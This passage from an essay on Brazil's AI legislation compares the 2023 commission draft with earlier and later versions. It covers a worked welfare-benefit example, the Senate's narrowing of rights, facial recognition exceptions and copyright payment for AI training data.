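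One reason for the difference is that Europeans already had stronger protection in other laws. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told the seminar that the EU's data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects, with certain exceptions. Even in those cases, people can ask for a human to intervene. Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law contains no such prohibition. It lets people ask for a review but doesn't require a human to do it. A risk-based law on the European model would therefore have left a bigger gap in protection in Brazil than in the EU.

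### A refused benefit under the two bills

At the hearing on 12 May, Jamila Venturini of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales described an InternetLab study of Brazil's emergency benefit, paid during the pandemic (Senado Federal, *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). An algorithm decided who would get the money, with no human review and no administrative appeal. The programme helped a large part of the population, but obsolete databases, registration errors, missing documents and poor internet access kept some people out. Many of those refused had to sue, which overloaded the courts.

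Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for such a benefit. An old database still lists her as employed, so the system rejects her application.

Under PL 21/2020, she could use the transparency principle to ask about the general criteria. That would tell her that employed people don't qualify, which she probably already knows. She could request a review under the data protection law, but the same system might conduct it using the same incorrect record. The bill sets no deadline for an explanation and creates no dedicated AI authority. If the agency doesn't correct the mistake, she will probably end up in court, as claimants did in 2020.

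Under the 2023 text the system is high-risk, because it is used to decide who can get public assistance. The agency has to hold public consultations before using it and publish its impact assessment, and either step might reveal that the database is out of date. If the mistake still happens, the woman can ask for an explanation and should have it within 15 days, or 30 if the agency extends the deadline. She can then correct her employment record and ask for a human to review the refusal. If the delay causes her a loss, she doesn't have to prove that the agency was careless.

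Her position is much better in theory, but the agency still needs enough staff to respond. A right to human review is worth little if thousands of people use it in the same week and there are ten reviewers. The exception in Article 10 is also a danger, because an agency could argue that the number of claims makes review impossible.

The difference is smaller if a bank's algorithm refuses her a loan. A 2011 law on credit histories already gives people some access to the criteria behind their scores, and consumer law makes it easier to claim damages. The 2023 text would still add a deadline, human review and an impact assessment. It would help people most in their dealings with the state, which Valente had put first in her speech.

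### Objections to the model

Industry mainly worried that heavy obligations would stop companies from using harmless systems. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, said that a self-driving vehicle planting seeds on a farm poses a very different risk from one on a city street. He wanted rules based on each system's purpose, clear penalties, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision.

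He spoke before the draft was written, and it includes much of what he wanted. It classifies systems by use, allows sandboxes and divides liability according to each company's part in the harm, which helps small suppliers. But for low-risk systems the draft presumes fault, which goes further than the ordinary fault-based liability he favoured. Companies would also need a way to answer requests about any AI system that affects people. This would be a minor cost for a large bank, but it could be a burden for a start-up with a few employees.

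The objection that Brazil was copying Europe is also partly justified. At the first meeting, Cueva listed examples from the EU's draft, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The commission's first two bans cover the same practices in very similar words. The liability rules impose strict liability for high-risk systems and presume fault for the rest, matching a European Parliament proposal that a speaker had described at the hearings. Of the 26 seminar speakers Cueva listed, only two represented organisations based in Latin America or Africa.

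Still, the commission's draft differs from the European proposal. Its chapter on individual rights has no equivalent there, and the members adapted other parts to Brazilian law. For example, they wrote "operator" where some foreign texts had "user", because in Brazil "user" usually means the consumer. Whether Brazil can enforce a borrowed rule matters more than where it came from. A regulator needs expertise to keep a high-risk list up to date, and the draft left the choice of that regulator to the government.

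Civil society groups had asked for stronger bans. Mendes reported that speakers on the risk panel had agreed that some uses needed to be banned or could be, and that they had mentioned facial recognition in public security. The draft allowed it if a federal law set the conditions. The draft's ban on social scoring was also narrow, because it covered public authorities but not companies. Its two bans on manipulation were broader, applying where a system led people to endanger their health or safety, or to act against the law's stated foundations, which included consumer protection. That could cover a system that tricks pensioners out of their savings, but the wording was vague. Mendes said that these two bans might not be much of an innovation, since consumer law already prohibited many such practices. The authority could extend the list later, but it had not yet been chosen, so campaigners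 had good reason to prefer bans that didn't depend on it.

Critics also objected that the commission lacked racial and regional diversity, even though it had justified its work partly by pointing to structural racism. The commission did devote a panel to bias and discrimination. The speakers included Silvio Almeida, of the Luiz Gama Institute, and Tarcízio Silva, a researcher who called for explicit anti-racist rules and ways to enforce them. The ban on indirect discrimination meets part of that demand. But Valente had asked at the start for a process that represented the range of people affected by AI, and the hearings only partly met that standard. Speakers had about fifteen minutes each, and the 18 members then wrote the text in meetings closed to the public.

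## What Congress did with the AI bill: facial recognition, copyright and the delayed vote

The commission's draft entered the Senate in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. Senators narrowed several of its rights and duties and added an obligation to pay for works used to train AI before passing it in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies has had the bill since March 2025 but hasn't voted on it.

### The bill's path through Congress

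In August 2023 the bill went to a temporary Senate committee on AI, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The committee held ten hearings in October and November and four more in 2024, and senators proposed more than 240 amendments. One attempt at a vote failed, which Brasil de Fato attributed to lobbying by technology companies and the industry confederation CNI, and to resistance from the right. The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, after Gomes withdrew some disputed passages under a deal between the government and the opposition. The full Senate passed it five days later, with four senators recorded against, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The same day, the Senate shelved PL 21/2020, the earlier bill of principles.

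The Chamber set up its own special committee in May 2025. Its chair, Luísa Canziani, promised a more technical and plural debate in an interview for Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025). The committee had held twelve hearings by the end of September, the first only to settle its work plan, according to Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. By their count, on average, 33 per cent of outside speakers came from the private sector and 22 per cent from civil society. Industry's real share was larger, because they classed Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, and the book publishers' union as civil society. They acknowledge that the line between the two categories is debatable.

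Neither the Senate's record nor the tables that Rodrigues and colleagues compiled list Valente as a speaker. The tables leave out a hearing on 10 September 2025, but the chair didn't name her among that day's guests either. Several of her former colleagues on the commission did testify, including its rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, who defended the draft in the Senate in 2023 and spoke in the Chamber in 2025.

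In June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, put off a vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, hadn't finished his report (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). This is sensible, because the Senate will decide whether to keep the Chamber's changes. In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies had no general AI law but already had to obey the electoral court's strict rules for the campaign.

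On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No report of a later vote has turned up. The Chamber passed a "big tech" bill on 3 December, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026), but that is the separate bill on digital competition.

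### What the Senate weakened

The Senate did most damage to the commission's model by narrowing individual rights. Under the commission's draft, people could ask for an explanation regardless of the system's risk class. The Senate kept the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone, but limited explanation, challenge and human review to people affected by high-risk systems. If lawmakers leave a harmful system off the high-risk list, its victims lose most of the tools the commission had given them. The Senate also dropped the draft's special liability rules, leaving compensation to consumer law and the Civil Code.

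The list therefore matters more than it did in 2023, and companies have less obligation to check whether it covers them. Gomes told the committee that the preliminary risk assessment in the draft was now good practice rather than compulsory, according to the Senado Federal transcript of 5 December. He presented the change as respect for economic freedom. But a company that never does the assessment may not realise that it has a high-risk system, or may prefer not to know.

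Gomes also took AI systems used by internet applications, including those that rank and recommend posts, off the high-risk list. He said the wording was too generic and could harm free expression. The commission hadn't listed these systems either; they were added during the Senate's work on the bill. Their removal still affects Valente's main concern about platforms, which is how their design spreads abuse. High-risk status would have required impact assessments of recommendation systems without making platforms liable for particular posts.

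Gomes also cited free expression as the reason for two cuts on information integrity, the idea that people should have access to reliable and accurate information. One removed risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from the criteria regulators use to identify new high-risk systems. The other deleted Article 31, which dealt with information integrity in generative AI. The bill still lists information integrity among its foundations but attaches no specific duty to it, a weakness the principles in PL 21/2020 also had.

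A regulator with power over "information integrity" could use it against content that the government disliked, a legitimate concern given Brazil's recent bitter fight over the "Fake News bill". The Senate could have addressed this by limiting the regulator to checking how systems worked. Instead, it removed free expression from the criteria for high-risk systems, so it would be harder to classify a system as high-risk for silencing people.

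The Senate rejected most of the amendments that would have strengthened protection for workers. Gomes said the text offered minimum guarantees that guide public policy, and left the rest to the government. He did accept support for training programmes. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) criticised setbacks to workers' rights and to the Constitution's promise of protection from automation, but backed the text as a whole. A coalition of digital rights groups also backed it, along with the banking federation, according to Gomes. Their support suggests they thought a weaker law, or none, would be worse than accepting the cuts.

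Some parts of the draft survived, including the open high-risk list, which lets regulators add uses if they give reasons. The Senate's version bans systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material and puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It also fills a gap in the draft by giving the data protection authority, ANPD, the central role in enforcement, although speakers in the Chamber disagreed about whether ANPD could handle that role.

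Valente does not assess any of these changes in the hearing records. The closest related material is the work of a federal government group on deepfakes, probably the one listed in her biography. João Brant, secretary for digital policy in the presidency's communications department, told the Chamber on 10 September 2025 that the group had about twenty specialists and would send the rapporteur its contributions. According to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript, the preliminary suggestions in his speech included banning non-consensual intimate deepfakes and adding protection against deepfakes to the bill's list of rights. He also wanted to protect satire, parody and criticism.

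Brant also argued that AI companies should bear some responsibility when their systems produce criminal deepfakes of public figures or misuse brands. He said a social network doesn't necessarily know that a user's video is fake, whereas an AI system makes the video at someone's request. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, though a request can look innocent, since a video of a famous doctor recommending a vitamin could be a joke or a fraudulent advertisement. These suggestions can't be attributed to Valente individually, but they fit her call for developers to prevent malicious use.

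### Facial recognition

In remote biometric identification, a street camera compares the face of everyone who walks past with a list of people the police want to find, and none of the passers-by has agreed to it. Unlocking a phone with your face only compares one face with the owner's.

The 2023 text didn't ban real-time identification in public places, but Article 15 made it hard to do lawfully. The police would have needed a judge's authorisation connected to an individual criminal case and a specific federal law, which didn't exist. In practice, this would have worked as a moratorium until Congress passed that law. The Senate moved real-time identification in public places to the list of prohibited systems in Article 13, but added four exceptions that need no further law.

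| Condition or use | 2023 text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate federal law | Required | Not required |
| Investigating a crime | Judge's authorisation; maximum sentence above two years | Judge's prior authorisation; reasonable signs of guilt; no other way to get the evidence; not a minor offence |
| Victims and missing people | Judge's authorisation | Allowed, as are searches during grave and imminent threats to life or safety |
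| Crimes in progress | Judge's authorisation | Allowed if the sentence exceeds two years; police inform a judge immediately |
| Fugitives and arrest warrants | No separate exception | Allowed |

For investigations, the Senate's safeguards are in some ways better than the commission's. But the last exception, for finding people with arrest warrants, largely undoes the ban. To find one such person, the police have to scan everybody, and there will always be someone with a warrant. São Paulo's Smart Sampa network already compares faces on the street with those of wanted people, and under the Senate's text the city could argue that the network should keep running.

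Police understandably want these systems, because no officer can remember thousands of faces and a warrant is of little use if nobody recognises the person. Cameras can also help find a missing child. The Senate's exception extends to restrictive measures ordered by a court, which could include an order for a violent man to stay away from his former partner. Another bill, PL 750/2026, proposes using AI to monitor men who have attacked women. These uses are appealing because Brazil enforces its laws on violence against women so badly.

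Even an accurate facial recognition system can produce mostly false alerts, because so many innocent people pass the cameras. Suppose, for illustration, that a network checks a million faces a day and wrongly matches one in 100,000. It will produce ten false alerts a day. If five wanted people also walk past and the system recognises all of them, two thirds of the alerts will still point to the wrong person. A count of arrests is therefore not enough to judge the system. To make that possible, a city also has to publish how many people its officers stopped by mistake and what happened to them.

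An officer can catch some of the errors by comparing the photographs before acting, but supporters of a full ban don't think that is enough. Some algorithms make more false matches for Black people, and police who put more cameras in poor districts will make more of their mistakes there. A more accurate system would reduce the errors but make it easier for the state to follow people to a protest or a clinic. This surveillance risk is the stronger argument for a full ban, because better technology increases it. The case against a full ban is strongest for missing-person searches, because they are urgent and the police could switch the system off afterwards.

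Valente had named facial recognition in policing as a candidate for prohibition when the commission first met. She didn't demand a ban, and she later approved a draft that allowed the technology under conditions. Her approval doesn't show whether she would accept the Senate's exception for warrants, which is much broader than anything in the commission's text.

### Copyright, from exception to payment

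Developers train a model that writes or makes music by copying huge numbers of works and using software to look for patterns in them, which is a form of text and data mining. This creates a legal difficulty because training on a song requires copying it, even if the model never reproduces it.

The commission treated this mainly as a matter of access. Under Article 42 of the 2023 text, research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries could mine works for AI without infringing copyright, as long as they took only what they needed and didn't compete with the normal use of the works. Other developers could do the same for analysis if they had lawful access and didn't communicate the works to the public, and neither group had to pay. It was unclear how far this covered a commercial music generator, since its songs might well compete with the originals.

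By contrast, creators' organisations from music, publishing, audiovisual work and journalism, including Pro-Música Brasil, asked senators in April 2024 to add protection for artists and performers (Pro-Música Brasil, 2024). The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat testified in July, and a group of artists went to the Senate on the day of the vote. Congresso em Foco reported that about 40 associations had formed a coalition to demand transparency, the right to refuse and payment.

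They got all of this in the Senate's text, as Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* set out on the day it passed. The chapter works in four steps:

- Under Article 62, developers must publish a summary of the protected content they used.
- Article 63 keeps a free exception for bodies such as research institutions, museums and libraries, but only for non-commercial purposes.
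- Outside that exception, Article 64 lets rightholders forbid developers to use their works. This is the opt-out.
- If a developer does use protected works, Article 65 requires it to pay the rightholders. They can negotiate individually or through a collective body, and can also choose to charge nothing.

The bill sets no fixed price. The price should take into account, among other things, the company's size and how much the system's output competes with the original works. Foreign rightholders qualify if they live in Brazil or if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

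The opt-out is less useful than it looks, because rightholders don't always control the websites where their work appears. In the Chamber, technology companies favoured an electronic version based on robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated programs shouldn't collect. A newspaper can edit its own file, but a songwriter can't edit those of the hundreds of other websites that carry her lyrics, so she depends on the disclosure rule to find out whether anyone has used them. Disclosure is probably the most important part of the chapter, because without it rightholders wouldn't know whom to refuse or charge.

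### The dispute over training

In *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro*, the singer Monte objects that AI depends on collecting vast numbers of works without their owners' explicit consent. She notes that companies defend free access by pointing to cures for cancer and the fight against hunger. This defence is weak for songs, because a model for cancer research has little use for them. But a general-purpose model requires a lot of varied text, and negotiating with every author would be impossible.

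Developers objected mainly to paying at the training stage. Two days before the committee's vote, Brasscom, an association of technology companies, called for "balanced" copyright rules in *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024). *PL 2338 de 2023*, a free-market institute's presentation to the Chamber, argued that detailed disclosure would expose the datasets and methods that give start-ups their advantage. It proposed that developers name only the databases they used, and that the mining exception be extended to companies that don't reproduce the works. The first proposal would leave authors unsure whether their works had been used, since a database's name may reveal nothing about its contents. The second would bring the bill back close to the commission's position.

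Rodrigues and colleagues describe the debate over whether to require payment for training or for commercial use as one of the most heated in the Chamber's hearings. Culture and publishing groups wanted to keep payment for training. Most technology companies said that licensing on the scale needed for training was impractical. They preferred an opt-out combined with payment linked to output, or some collective scheme.

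Juliano Maranhão, a law professor who sat on the commission with Valente, took a position between them. In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, he questions whether training infringes copyright, but says authors should get a fair share of what companies earn by selling generative AI. He also wants Brazilian culture to be present in the new systems, which he contrasts with "digital colonialism".

One practical advantage of linking payment to sales is that a start-up in Recife would owe money only once it had customers. A company that trained its model in California could also hardly claim that its sales in Brazil took place abroad, though it could claim that about the copying. But nobody can reliably trace a generated song back to the works that influenced it, so the money would have to be divided by some rough formula.

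The Senate's text is more restrictive for researchers than the commission's, because the free exception depends on a non-commercial purpose. A university could mine newspapers to study political speech, but if it later licensed the resulting model to a company, it might have needed permission from the start. Publishers reasonably respond that an unlimited exemption for universities would let companies do their training through them.

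Valente knows both sides of this dispute from her work on copyright history and access to knowledge, and from her time at Creative Commons. She raised the copyright question in the commission without saying how to settle it, and later approved the collective draft with its mining exception. The hearing records contain nothing from her on the Senate's payment rule, and we can't infer her view from her background in open licensing, since someone could support free access for libraries and still want a company to pay for using a novelist's work.

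### Would the money reach authors?

Under Article 65, payment goes to *titulares*, the people or companies that hold the rights, who may not have created the work. Brazilian law lets authors transfer their economic rights by contract, and many do so because a publisher or record company won't take their work otherwise. The letter of April 2024 was written on behalf of creators and performers, but broadcasters, newspapers and record companies signed it alongside authors' societies.

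The problem is clearest in journalism. If a newspaper owns the rights to its reporters' articles and licenses its archive to an AI developer, Article 65 treats the paper as the rightholder and doesn't require it to share the money with the reporters. The journalists' federation, Fenaj, asked the Chamber to make payment to journalists and other creators compulsory. Its representative said that Brazilian journalism lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, or 18 per cent. Most of those losses came before generative AI was in wide use, so they are poor evidence of harm from training, but they do show how little power reporters have to bargain with their employers for a share.

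Musicians are in a better position, since their collecting societies already divide royalties among songwriters, performers, publishers and producers. But the societies base payments on how often each song is played, and AI training produces no play count. A developer may use a hit and a little-known song once each. If R$100 million were divided equally among ten million works, each would earn R$10, and the owners of large catalogues would collect nearly all of the money.

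The objection is largely right about the text the Senate passed, but it supports amending Article 65 more than dropping it. Authors who kept their rights would receive the money directly, and collective bargaining would help those too small to negotiate with a technology company. For authors who did not keep their rights, the Chamber could reserve a fixed share of the money and forbid contracts that sign that share away.
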